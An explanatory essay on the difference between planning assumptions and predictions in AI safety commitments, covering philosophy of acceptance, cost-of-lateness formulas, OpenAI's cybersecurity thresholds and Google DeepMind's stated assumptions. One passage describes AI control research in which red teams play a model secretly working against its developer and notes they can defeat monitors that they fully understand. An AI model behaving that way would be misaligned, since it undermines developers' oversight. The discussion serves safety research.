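# Planning Assumptions and Predictions in AI Safety Cases and Company Commitments

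## What a planning assumption is and how it differs from a prediction

A planning assumption is something that a person or organisation treats as true when making a plan, whether or not they think it likely. A prediction, or forecast, is a claim that something will happen, or will happen with a given probability. Companies that develop advanced AI and the lawmakers who regulate them use both. Strong safeguards can take months or years to build, and nobody knows exactly what AI systems will be able to do by the time the safeguards are ready.

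Suppose a developer publishes a prediction, "AI will be able to do all our researchers' work by the end of 2028", and a planning assumption, "we are planning as if AI will be able to do all our researchers' work by the end of 2028". If the company still needs its researchers when 2029 begins, the prediction was false. The planning assumption is harder to fault, since it may have led the company to tighten its security early, and that may have been worthwhile anyway. It deserves criticism if the plan built on it does badly, for example because the company spent its safety budget on a distant danger and neglected a near one. The plan can also fail even if the prediction is correct. If AI can do all the researchers' work by early 2027, the prediction is correct, but a company that scheduled its safeguards for late 2028 is more than a year behind.

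OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) contains a prediction and a planning assumption in the same sentence. The scores of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI wrote that it expected coming models to stay on this path, which is a prediction. In preparation, it was "planning and evaluating as though" any new model might reach the High level in cybersecurity, which is a planning assumption. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model is High if it can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems through flaws unknown to the defenders, or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

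Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and reported in its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) that the model did not reach High. That result did not refute the plan, because OpenAI had never claimed that the next model would reach High. In the same document, OpenAI also made a bare prediction that models would cross the High threshold "in the near future". This could have proved false, though without a date it would have taken some time to be sure. It came true. By August 2026, OpenAI had assessed its model GPT-5.6 Sol at High, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

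OpenAI's assumption was cautious, meaning that it leaned toward overestimating the danger and so led to more safeguards. When a cautious assumption proves false, the usual result is wasted effort and some inconvenience to users. A permissive assumption leans toward underestimating the danger or overestimating the time before it arrives, and so allows work to go ahead. One example is assuming that a model will not gain a dangerous skill in the months before its next full test. If that proves false, the model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are in place.

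### Belief and acceptance

Philosophers have studied the attitude behind a planning assumption, which they call acceptance. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argued that beliefs are only part of what guides people's decisions. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another, even when it is relevant to both.

Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, quotes Bratman's example of a planner who must decide whether to do a building project all at once or in two stages, and is unsure of having enough money. The carpenter, the plumber and the other contractors can each give only a range of possible costs. To be careful, the planner assumes that every bill will come in at the top of its range, and checks whether the money would cover that total. The planner knows the total is almost certainly too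 high, since every contractor would have to hit the maximum, but uses it to decide whether to do all the work at once. If someone offered a bet on the actual total, the planner would name a more likely figure, because the aim would then be to predict it accurately.

Unlike acceptance, belief does not shift between contexts, because it is supposed to fit the facts, and the facts about the plumber's bill are the same at the bank as at the betting table. Acceptance belongs to a particular decision, and decisions differ in their consequences. In another of Bratman's cases, a close friend is accused of a terrible crime on strong evidence. Loyalty may be a good reason to take the friend's innocence for granted when writing a dinner invitation, but a bad reason to do so on the jury. Similarly, a developer's security team might assume that a capability arrives in 2028 while its finance team budgets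 for a later date, though at least one team would have to be wrong if these were predictions.

The other main difference is that acceptance can be voluntary. Cohen (1992), in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, distinguishes belief, which is a passive feeling, from acceptance, which is an active policy of using something as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. People can choose to adopt a policy, but they cannot normally choose to believe something. A large cash prize for believing that a model is harmless would give someone a reason to want the belief, but only evidence would be likely to produce it. Similarly, a company's board can vote to plan on 2028, but it cannot make itself find 2028 likely by voting. Some philosophers hold that people can sometimes believe at will, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* sets out several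 defences of that view.

Cohen also held that belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty, while acceptance is all or nothing. This is why a planning assumption usually has no probability attached. The developer either applies the safeguards or doesn't. Cohen added that a person who accepts a claim must also accept whatever they can see follows from it, which is not true of belief. A developer that plans as though a model would be dangerous in the wrong hands must therefore also plan as though theft of the model would be dangerous. A plan that ignored this consequence would be open to criticism regardless of what the model turned out to be capable of.

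Bratman gave five kinds of reason for accepting something one does not believe. Acceptance can simplify a person's reasoning, guard against the worse of two errors, give people who work together a common premise, or honour a special relationship such as friendship. The fifth reason is that planning sometimes cannot begin without it. Bratman's example is a soldier who writes in a morning letter that he doubts he will live through the day, then plans that day's tour of the battlefield assuming he will be alive to make it. Military planners have made this kind of acceptance part of their doctrine. The US joint planning manual, according to Small Wars Journal, defines an assumption as a supposition that planners presume true in the absence of facts, and requires it to be "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue".

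Paglieri denies that any of this requires a separate attitude. On his reading, the builder believes that the highest total is unlikely but possible, believes that it would bring serious financial trouble, and wants to avoid that trouble. This already explains the caution, so "acceptance" is at best shorthand for those beliefs and that wish. OpenAI's next step fits this analysis fairly well, because it combined a belief about a possibility with a wish to be careful. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time and turned on the matching safeguards. The company explained in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

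The dispute makes little difference to telling an assumption from a prediction, since on either account an assumption can still be sound if the event never happens. It matters more for judging the assumption. On Paglieri's version, a critic should ask how likely the planner thinks the event is and how bad it would be to meet it unprepared. Bratman's version is closer to how organisations run. The engineers who configure servers and review user accounts cannot each weigh the odds that a model is dangerous every time they make a choice. They need one shared premise, and they need to know when it has changed.

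### Five kinds of statement

Public documents about AI mix predictions and planning assumptions with scenarios, targets and commitments. The table gives an example of each about the same event, the arrival of AI that can do all of a developer's research.

| Kind | Example | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "AI will probably be able to do this by the end of 2028." | The event does not happen |
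| Planning assumption | "We are building our security as if AI will be able to do this by the end of 2028." | The plan does badly |
| Scenario | "In one of the four futures we examine, AI can do this by the end of 2028." | The story is incoherent or implausible, or is no help in testing plans |
| Target | "We aim to build AI that can do this by the end of 2028." | The speaker falls short |
| Commitment | "We will not put such an AI to work until outside experts have reviewed it." | The speaker breaks it |

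Judging a prediction that gives a probability takes more than one outcome. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been good. A critic would look at many of the forecaster's 70% predictions and check whether about seven in ten came true.

Scenarios are the easiest to mistake for predictions because they describe the future in detail. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, defines them as alternative images of the future "without ascribed likelihoods". *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), likewise presents a set of futures for stress-testing policy and says they are not predictions. A scenario also commits people to less than a planning assumption does. Bratman distinguished accepting something from merely supposing it, and the difference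 shows in what people do afterwards. Officials can suppose for an afternoon that AI has displaced a third of office workers, discuss the consequences, and change nothing. Once they accept it as a planning assumption, they have to start budgeting for it.

Someone who sets a target is partly responsible for the outcome. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes Altman's caveat: "We may totally fail at this goal". A reporter for The Information called the same dates a "very specific prediction". That reading is understandable, since a company seldom announces a goal it thinks is hopeless, but a target can be worth setting even when the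 odds of meeting it are too low for a good forecast.

A commitment binds the speaker's own conduct. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety rules that define the High level, commits the company not to deploy a model at that level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Commitments can change. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. But a company that withdraws a commitment owes a kind of explanation that a forecaster does not owe for changing a number.

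One document can contain several of these. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which is a commitment. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", so those are targets. It also makes a prediction about itself when it says it expects to keep meeting its own recommended standard on some weapons risks but declines to guarantee this.

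### Telling them apart

When the wording of a statement doesn't settle whether it is a prediction or a planning assumption, a reader can ask whether the speaker would bet on it at the odds it implies. Someone who predicts that an event will probably happen should be willing to take an even bet on it, but someone who is only planning for the event need not be. By this test, OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex was a planning assumption, because a company can say it "cannot rule out" a capability without being willing to bet on it at even odds. Altman, however, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), stating as fact something stronger than the system card supported.

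A statement that includes a probability is almost certainly a prediction. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that a statement isn't a prediction, since people often make forecasts without numbers, as OpenAI did with "in the near future".

The most useful question to ask about a statement in a policy is what would change if it were false. A false prediction should lead the forecaster to revise some beliefs. If a planning assumption is false, somebody may have to redo part or all of the plan, depending on how much of it relied on the assumption. If nothing would change, the statement was probably not part of the plan, even if it was labelled an assumption. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change in the plan. Planners can choose a signpost for a load-bearing assumption, meaning an observable event or measurement that they agree in advance to treat as a sign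 that the assumption is failing.

The difference matters because people can easily turn a planning assumption into a prediction when they repeat it. Two news outlets covered OpenAI's December 2025 post on the day it appeared. Coulton (2025) reported in Bloomberg that OpenAI was "assuming" a high risk from new models, and the headline kept the words "Planning as Though". Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) instead presented the high risk as something OpenAI considered likely. Axios had some basis for this, since OpenAI expected the steep rise in scores to continue. But when GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High the following week, a reader of that headline could fairly have concluded that OpenAI had been wrong.

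### Where the assumptions sit

Planning assumptions about AI progress appear mainly in scaling policies, safety cases and laws. A scaling policy is a developer's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are examples. Each contains capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Developers may also keep a safety buffer, a margin between the level at which a test raises a warning and the level they believe to be dangerous.

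Developers have used effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, to judge how far a new model has advanced beyond the last one they tested. If a company trains with three times as much computation and its algorithms are three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach, which allows two kinds of safety case for misuse risks. In an inability case, the developer argues from test results that the model lacks the skills to cause the harm. If the model has those skills, the developer relies instead on stress tests of the safeguards. An inability case describes a model at the time of testing, so anyone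 who relies on it later is assuming that users have not since found ways to get more capability out of the same model.

Lawmakers have mostly used compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply. They are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act both use these thresholds to help identify the most capable models, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's models that fall under either law. A legislature that writes such a threshold into law assumes that training computation will remain a fair guide to what a model can do.

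## What justifies planning on something you do not expect

Planners usually assume something they do not expect for one of three reasons. The first is caution, where the assumption guards against the worse of two errors. The second is tractability, where planning cannot begin without an assumption. Bratman lists both. The third is leverage, where the plan can make a difference only if the assumption holds.

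These reasons can conflict. Planning for caution tends to mean assuming an earlier date, while planning for leverage can mean assuming a later one, because a project that takes five years to produce results is useless if the capability arrives in two.

### Caution and the price of being late

Suppose a developer is building safeguards against a capability that will arrive T months from now. The developer doesn't know T, but F(t) is the probability it gives to the capability having arrived by month t. Each month that the safeguards stand ready before they are necessary costs a, in staff, computing power and slower work. Each month that the capability exists without safeguards costs b. A developer that is ready at month t then has an expected cost of

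C(t) = a × E[max(T − t, 0)] + b × E[max(t − T, 0)]

where E means the average over all the possible arrival dates, weighted by their probability.

To find the cheapest t, consider putting off readiness by one more month. If the capability has not arrived by month t, which has probability 1 − F(t), the delay saves a. If it has arrived, which has probability F(t), the delay costs another b. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a(1 − F(t)) is larger than bF(t), so the expected cost is lowest where the two are equal:

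F(t) = a / (a + b)

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after the seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come.

Suppose being late is nine times as bad for a developer as being early, so that b = 9a. The formula then gives F(t) = 1/10, so the developer should be ready by the month when it thinks there is a 10% chance that the capability has already arrived. Suppose also that T has a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates, with a median of 36 months and a log standard deviation of 0.7. The 10th percentile of a normal curve lies 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, so the target is 36 × e^(−1.28 × 0.7), or about 15 months. The developer should plan for month 15, even though it thinks the capability is as likely to arrive after month 36 as before it.

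This plan will look wasteful nine times out of ten. On average, the safeguards would be ready about 32 months before the capability arrived. But the plan's expected cost is about 35a, compared with about 79a for a developer that aims for month 36. About 62a of that 79a comes from months spent exposed.

The target depends heavily on the cost ratio:

| Cost of a month late, relative to a month early | Percentile to plan for | Readiness date |
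|---|---|---|
| One third | 75th | Month 58 |
| Equal | 50th | Month 36 |
| 3 times | 25th | Month 22 |
| 9 times | 10th | Month 15 |
| 99 times | 1st | Month 7 |

As the top row shows, the same rule can justify planning on a later date than the planner expects, if preparing too early would be worse than preparing too late.

The monthly cost b is a simplification, because a thief who copies a model does all the damage at once and the developer cannot get the model back. If being late causes a single loss D, however short the delay, the developer should be ready when the chance of the capability arriving in the next month, given that it hasn't arrived yet, first reaches a/D. With the same distribution and D equal to the cost of 100 months of early readiness, that happens between months 9 and 10.

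The rule can also narrow disagreements about timing. *Broad Timelines* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of science. Ord's 80% range runs from three years to a century. The paper also reports the forecast at the time of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median was 2030, eight years before Ord's, with a 10% chance of arrival within a year. If being unprepared is nine times as bad as preparing needlessly, the rule calls for being ready by the time the chance of arrival reaches 10%, which is three years for Ord and one for Kokotajlo. The comparison is rough because the two definitions differ, but a government advised by both would have no good reason to wait for them to agree before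 preparing.

Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to hedge against early arrival, because that is when the world would be least prepared. He is less sure about people who already work on AI safety, some of whom may be betting on an early date rather than hedging against it. Someone who plans only for the next three years is unlikely to found a research field, finish a doctorate or train students. Planners who count only money and staff will set a, the cost of being early, too low, because it also includes these lost projects.

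### An argument from caution

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research argued that AI companies should have a plan in case AI can replace one of their top researchers by 2027. This was Hobbhahn's median forecast, but the argument only requires readers to find the date plausible, for example by giving it a chance of more than 10%. Hobbhahn doesn't say how much worse it would be to be unprepared than to prepare unnecessarily. By the formula, being unprepared would have to be at least nine times as bad for a 10% chance to justify preparing.

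The argument is stronger for safeguards that take a long time to build. Hobbhahn suspects that some of the security measures a company will need when it automates its research take a few years to develop and do not feel urgent yet. Such measures will be ready in time only if work on them starts well before the danger looks likely. In the worked example, a safeguard that takes a year to build must be started by month 3, almost three years before the median arrival date.

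Ord notes that many staunch proponents of long timelines now expect human-level AI in just 10 or 20 years. A forecast like that can still give some probability to a much earlier date, as Ord's own does, and that is enough for Hobbhahn's argument.

Hobbhahn also makes what the post calls conservative assumptions about safety, namely that there will be no major breakthrough in techniques for understanding or supervising AI, that there will be no major international treaty, and that nobody will be willing to stop racing. These are cautious for a safety researcher deciding which tools to build. But a company's board might use the last one as an excuse not to slow down, since it assumes rivals never will. Whether an assumption is cautious or permissive therefore depends on the decision being made. One commenter noted that the post also assumes governments will not react in time. The commenter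 found this reasonable but pointed out that it leaves out work that could make governments more likely to act, such as demonstrating dangerous capabilities to officials.

### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science use the term inductive risk for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner's classic paper *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A factory should demand strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but can accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to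 be, before the first atomic test, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher who revived the argument decades later, holds that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and set their burdens of proof accordingly. She applied this to the choices scientists make during a study as well as to its conclusion. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, for instance, pathologists had to decide whether ambiguous tissue slides showed tumours. People who grade dangerous-capability tests face similar choices when a model completes most of a task.

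One objection is that scientists can report a probability and leave it to others to decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Other critics separate deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and say that only the second involves values. Adopting a planning assumption is deciding how to act, so even these critics should agree that the consequences of error affect how much evidence an assumption needs.

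This suggests that a cautious assumption needs only to be plausible, while a permissive one needs evidence as strong as a forecast's. How far this holds depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose a developer must decide whether to treat a new model as dangerous, and p is the probability that it is. Let a be the loss from unnecessary safeguards and b the loss from lacking necessary ones. Treating the model as dangerous has the lower expected loss when p is greater than a/(a + b). If b = 9a, the cautious assumption is justified when p is just over 10%, while the permissive one is justified only if the developer is more than 90% sure that the model is safe.

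The rule is therefore too lenient on permissive assumptions. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that a model is safe can honestly predict that it is "probably safe", but given these consequences of error, a developer would still be wrong to treat it as safe.

The rule can also justify too much caution. "Plausible" has to mean more likely than a/(a + b), a threshold that rises as safeguards become more burdensome. Developers also face many plausible dangers at once and cannot fully protect against all of them. This problem has come up for researchers on AI control, who design ways to use a model safely even if it is secretly working against its developer. They have a "red team" play the hostile model. Hobbhahn notes that the red team can almost certainly win if it knows everything the defenders know and can train against their methods, and suggests giving it only what a model would have in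 a realistic deployment. This keeps the cautious assumption that the model is hostile but drops powers it would be unlikely to have.

### The case for treating assumptions like forecasts

Some of this reasoning supports the opposite view, that planners should give the same evidence for an assumption as for a forecast. The formula for caution contains F, so a planner who cannot forecast cannot use it. It also depends on the early tail of the forecast, which is harder to check than the middle. With the median fixed at 36 months, lowering the log standard deviation from 0.7 to 0.4 moves the target from month 15 to month 22, and raising it to 1.0 moves the target to month 10. Two planners could therefore agree on the median and still disagree by a year about when to be ready. They also have to estimate b, which means predicting how much harm an unprotected model would do.

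A related worry is that people can protect convenient beliefs by calling them "only an assumption". Ord expects many government ministers, on hearing that experts disagree about timing, to pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find that outcome credible. If pressed for evidence, the mayor could say that this was only an assumption, not a prediction. But under the formula, a 20% chance is high enough to justify preparing if being unprepared for an eruption would be more than four times as bad as preparing unnecessarily.

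Cautious planners can mislead people too. Hobbhahn wrote that a plan lacking any of the post's most important safeguards would very likely have catastrophically bad results. A commenter objected that some of these steps could reduce risk without being essential. Hobbhahn agreed and said it was more accurate that skipping them clearly exceeded an acceptable level of risk, which can be true even when catastrophe is far from certain. A planner who treats the original wording as a forecast and then adds a margin for caution will count the same caution twice. If a worried forecaster in the worked example lowers the median from 36 months to 24 out of caution, the 10th percentile falls from month 15 to month 10, and the planner can't tell how much of the change came from evidence.

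These objections show that planners have to forecast, but not that they have to predict the most likely date. A developer deciding whether to be ready by month 15 needs to know whether the chance that the capability will arrive by then is at least 10%. Whether the median is 36 months or 60 matters only as evidence about that chance. Evidence far too weak to support the claim that the capability will arrive by month 15 may be enough to show that the chance is at least 10%.

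The best protection against convenient assumptions is to publish the probability separately from the judgment of how bad each error would be. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgments in their work because judgments made unconsciously escape scrutiny. A developer could likewise say that it gives early arrival a 12% chance and considers preparing too late nine times as bad as preparing too early. Critics could then challenge either number. If the developer says only that it is "planning conservatively", they can't tell which number they disagree with.

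Planners who distrust all the available probabilities can use minimax regret, a decision rule that compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight and picks the one whose worst shortfall is smallest. The only forecast it requires is a range. Suppose the developer is confident only that the capability will arrive between months 12 and 120, and that b is still 9a. If the developer is ready at month t, its worst regret is a(120 − t) from being early and 9a(t − 12) from being late. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which gives t = 22.8, or about month 23.

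Minimax regret still requires judgment, because its answer depends heavily on the ends of the range, which somebody has to choose. If the developer decides that arrival could come as late as month 240, the answer moves to about month 35, even though the early danger is unchanged. The rule works best when engineers know the earliest and latest possible dates fairly well but have no idea which dates in between are likely. It is poorly suited to AI forecasts that range from three years to a century.

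### Planning for the futures where a plan can help

Leverage can justify an assumption even when errors in either direction would do equal harm. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline is right. Planners should weigh leverage together with the probability of that timeline. If someone thinks AI research is three times as likely to be automated by 2035 as by 2027, work aimed at 2027 is the better choice only if it would do more than three times as much good in its scenario as work aimed at 2035 would do in its own.

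People often argue that preparing for early dates does the most good, because fewer people are doing it and the risk of AI taking over is higher. Forethought, a research organisation, replies that later dates allow more time to gather money, train researchers and understand the problem. By its rough estimates, a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if full automation of AI research came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize extreme power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about one and a half points in the 2027 case. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately could reduce the risk by that much more in the 2027 case. Donors probably couldn't, because it takes time to spend large sums well.

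A researcher and a donor who share a forecast can therefore reasonably plan on different dates. Ord reasons similarly about writing a book. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. If AI does arrive by then, the book will be too late, but the book could still be worth writing for the other four cases in five.

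Leverage is a poor argument for ignoring a bad future that is likely. In the comments on Hobbhahn's post, one person described a future in which better algorithms let almost anyone train a superintelligence. The commenter argued that regulation would be more or less useless in that future, so planners should mostly ignore it when making decisions but still count it in their forecasts. Another commenter replied, "But I'm approx 80% confident that's the world we're in!" On that estimate, regulation could help in only about 20% of cases. A plan designed for the other 80% could match the value of regulation by doing a quarter as much good where it applied. The first commenter later suggested work that could help in the harder case, such as better technical safety and defences against biological weapons, so ignoring that case entirely would have been a mistake.

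The trouble grows when planners make several hopeful assumptions. If a plan needs five independent things to go right and each has a 60% chance, all five will happen about 8% of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who considers human extinction very likely, has warned against assuming away each fact that would doom a plan, because planners who do this end up planning for a future that has almost no chance of happening. He reportedly said that a person can do this about once before it becomes a bad idea. Making several cautious assumptions is less harmful. Bratman's builder, who assumes the highest price from every contractor, will at worst put off some of the work unnecessarily.

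Jeffrey Ladish defended a limited form of hopeful planning in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. In card games, an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win, and good players plan around drawing one. Ladish distinguished unlikely things that are comfortable to assume from things that must go right in any plan that avoids extinction. If every workable plan needs the same unlikely event, planners don't give up a better plan by assuming it will happen. Some of the conditions that Hobbhahn's post assumes may be of this kind, such as company leaders being trustworthy enough to use their first very powerful AI for safety research.

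It is hard to know that no other plan would work. Commenters on Ladish's post pointed out that card players can often work out all their outs, while people facing a new technology cannot. Someone who wrongly believes there is only one way to avoid disaster may accept terrible side effects to pursue it. Ladish agreed that finding real outs is very hard, and advised people who have none to keep looking instead of settling for the closest thing. This advice is sound for using leverage in general, and a planner should make some effort to check that nothing can be done about a likely future before ignoring it.

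### When a plan needs some picture of the future

Planners may need to assume something to make a problem tractable, but that need doesn't justify choosing one assumption over another. Hobbhahn assumes that the first AI able to replace top researchers will have the same basic design as today's models, with more training and some improvements. Without an assumption like this, it would be hard to know what a monitoring system should look for. Hobbhahn's post lists the assumption as conservative, but it may be partly permissive. Forethought suggests that the current approach might be unusually safe, because models learn a great deal about human values from human writing before developers train them to act. If so, assuming that this approach will continue makes the problem look easier than it may turn out to be.

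The assumption also becomes less reliable as the planned date moves further away. Ord notes that neither large language models nor the transformer, the design they run on, existed nine years before *Broad Timelines*. Taking today's technology for granted is reasonable in a plan for 2028 but much less justified in one for 2035.

Planners can sometimes avoid an assumption by preparing for both possibilities. Many current models write out their reasoning before acting, and Hobbhahn does not assume that people will always be able to read it. The main defence is to monitor that reasoning closely if people can read it, and to use control methods that work without it if they can't. Each defence also serves as a backup for the other. But covering every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions would take 1,024 plans. Planners therefore have to assume most of the answers, and methods such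 as assumption-based planning help them find the ones a plan depends on most.

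## The assumptions developers state about AI progress

Google DeepMind has published the fullest list of assumptions behind a developer's safety plan. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues listed five assumptions about AI progress behind the company's approach, gave evidence for each, and explained how each shaped the approach. They were planning for AI that would match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They call all five "core assumptions", but the five serve different purposes in the plan.

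| Assumption | What depends on it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Developers keep building AI with today's basic methods | The choice of safety techniques | Close to a prediction; permissive if new methods take over |
| AI does not stop improving at human level | Using AI to help supervise AI | Cautious |
| Powerful AI might arrive by 2030 | Favouring safeguards that the company can add quickly | Cautious |
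| Progress might speed up once AI does research | Using AI to speed up safety work | Cautious |
| Capabilities do not leap ahead of the resources that go into them | Finding problems by testing each model, and leaving remote risks for later | Permissive |

### Today's methods continue

Shah and colleagues assume that today's methods will remain the main way to make AI more capable for the foreseeable future. These methods are using ever more computation and data, having systems learn and search, and improving the algorithms. Most of the plan's techniques depend on this assumption. For example, Shah and colleagues work on making feedback accurate because they expect models to keep learning from it.

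Much of their argument is an ordinary forecast. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, while better algorithms halved the computation that language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. Together, these trends would raise effective compute about elevenfold a year. If the growth in computation continues, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's did. Shah and colleagues cite a study of possible obstacles in electricity, chips, data and the time a network takes to process each step, which concluded that none would prevent a run of that size. They also know of no other method that comes close to competing with today's, and any new method would lack the money and trained staff that today's attract.

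The rest of the argument is pragmatic. Shah and colleagues look only as far as 2030, though they expect today's methods to last beyond that, partly because they cannot make well-informed estimates for later years and partly because long-range planning is hard in a fast-moving field. They also say that nobody could develop an effective strategy "in the absence of a basic model of how AI will be developed". This is a reason to assume some model of AI development, so the choice of today's methods in particular has to rest on the evidence about scaling.

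They consider two ways the assumption could fail. If progress slows drastically before AI becomes dangerous, much of their research will lose its relevance, but the plan will "fail relatively gracefully" because there will be less to protect against. If a new kind of AI replaces today's, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to rethink the whole approach. The assumption therefore errs on the side of caution if progress stalls, but not if a new kind of AI arrives. The timing of a stall also matters, because the danger would remain if progress stopped just after AI became able to help with severe attacks.

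Shah and colleagues mention another permissive assumption outside their list of five, that dangerous capabilities will arise in advanced models built by centralised developers. If these capabilities instead came from combining parts that were each easy to copy, protecting one part would not block access, because an attacker could rebuild that part without the safeguards.

### More danger and less time

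The assumptions about human level, timing and acceleration all lead the company to prepare for a harder situation than it may face. Shah and colleagues looked for a principled reason why AI would stop improving at human level and found none. They point out that the best chess program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, while the human record was 2882. This gap gives the program an expected score of about 98.8% against the highest-rated human player in history. AI had also overtaken people at Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins, and newer systems could handle a much wider range of tasks.

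People cannot easily judge work they don't understand, so the plan uses AI to help them. In one version, two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. If AI did stop at human level, the company would have built better supervision than it needed, which is a much smaller mistake than having people approve work they cannot check.

Shah and colleagues claim that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and that it could plausibly come by 2030. They note that a 2016 survey of AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and that by 2023 the date had moved up to 2047. They also recall that Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Almost any arrival date would be consistent with the claim that the date is uncertain,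 but the plan depends on 2030 being plausible. The company therefore favours "anytime" safeguards, which it can quickly add to existing training methods, and leaves slower, more fundamental research out of the plan.

This choice could turn out badly if powerful AI takes longer to arrive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed that it might arrive by 2030. But Mowshowitz (2025) warned in *On Google's Safety Plan* that it would be a major mistake for everyone to give up on longer-term research, and he doubted that universities would fill the gap.

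To decide whether AI could speed up its own development, Shah and colleagues use a model of research from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of A is

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

where θ is a constant, β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c, then better software means more research. Effort becomes I = cA, and the growth rate becomes

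(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. If λ = 1, for example, a λ/β ratio of 1.25 would mean that each doubling of efficiency took about 13% less time than the last, while a ratio of 0.83 would mean that each took about 15% longer.

The 0.83 figure is an estimate for computer chess, the field with the best data. Its standard error is 0.15, so the true ratio could easily be above 1. The median estimates for several other fields, including computer vision, were above 1, but the differences were not statistically significant. The model also overestimates growth by leaving out the computing power that experiments need, and underestimates it by holding the stock of computers fixed.

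This evidence is too weak to predict that AI progress will take off, but it is enough for a cautious assumption. The plan is therefore to have AI do more of the safety research, and eventually the vast majority of the intellectual work. Later evidence makes acceleration seem more likely. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, noted that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, even though training compute was not growing any faster than before.

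### The case for continuity

The plan's most important permissive assumption is that AI's general capabilities will not leap ahead of the computation, data and research effort that go into them. Shah and colleagues call this approximate continuity. It allows Google DeepMind to test its safety methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next. It also lets the company prepare only for abilities it can foresee and put off work on more distant ones, such as superintelligence. Shah and colleagues think they would very likely have missed a major problem if AI went in a single step from chatbots to replacing all human work.

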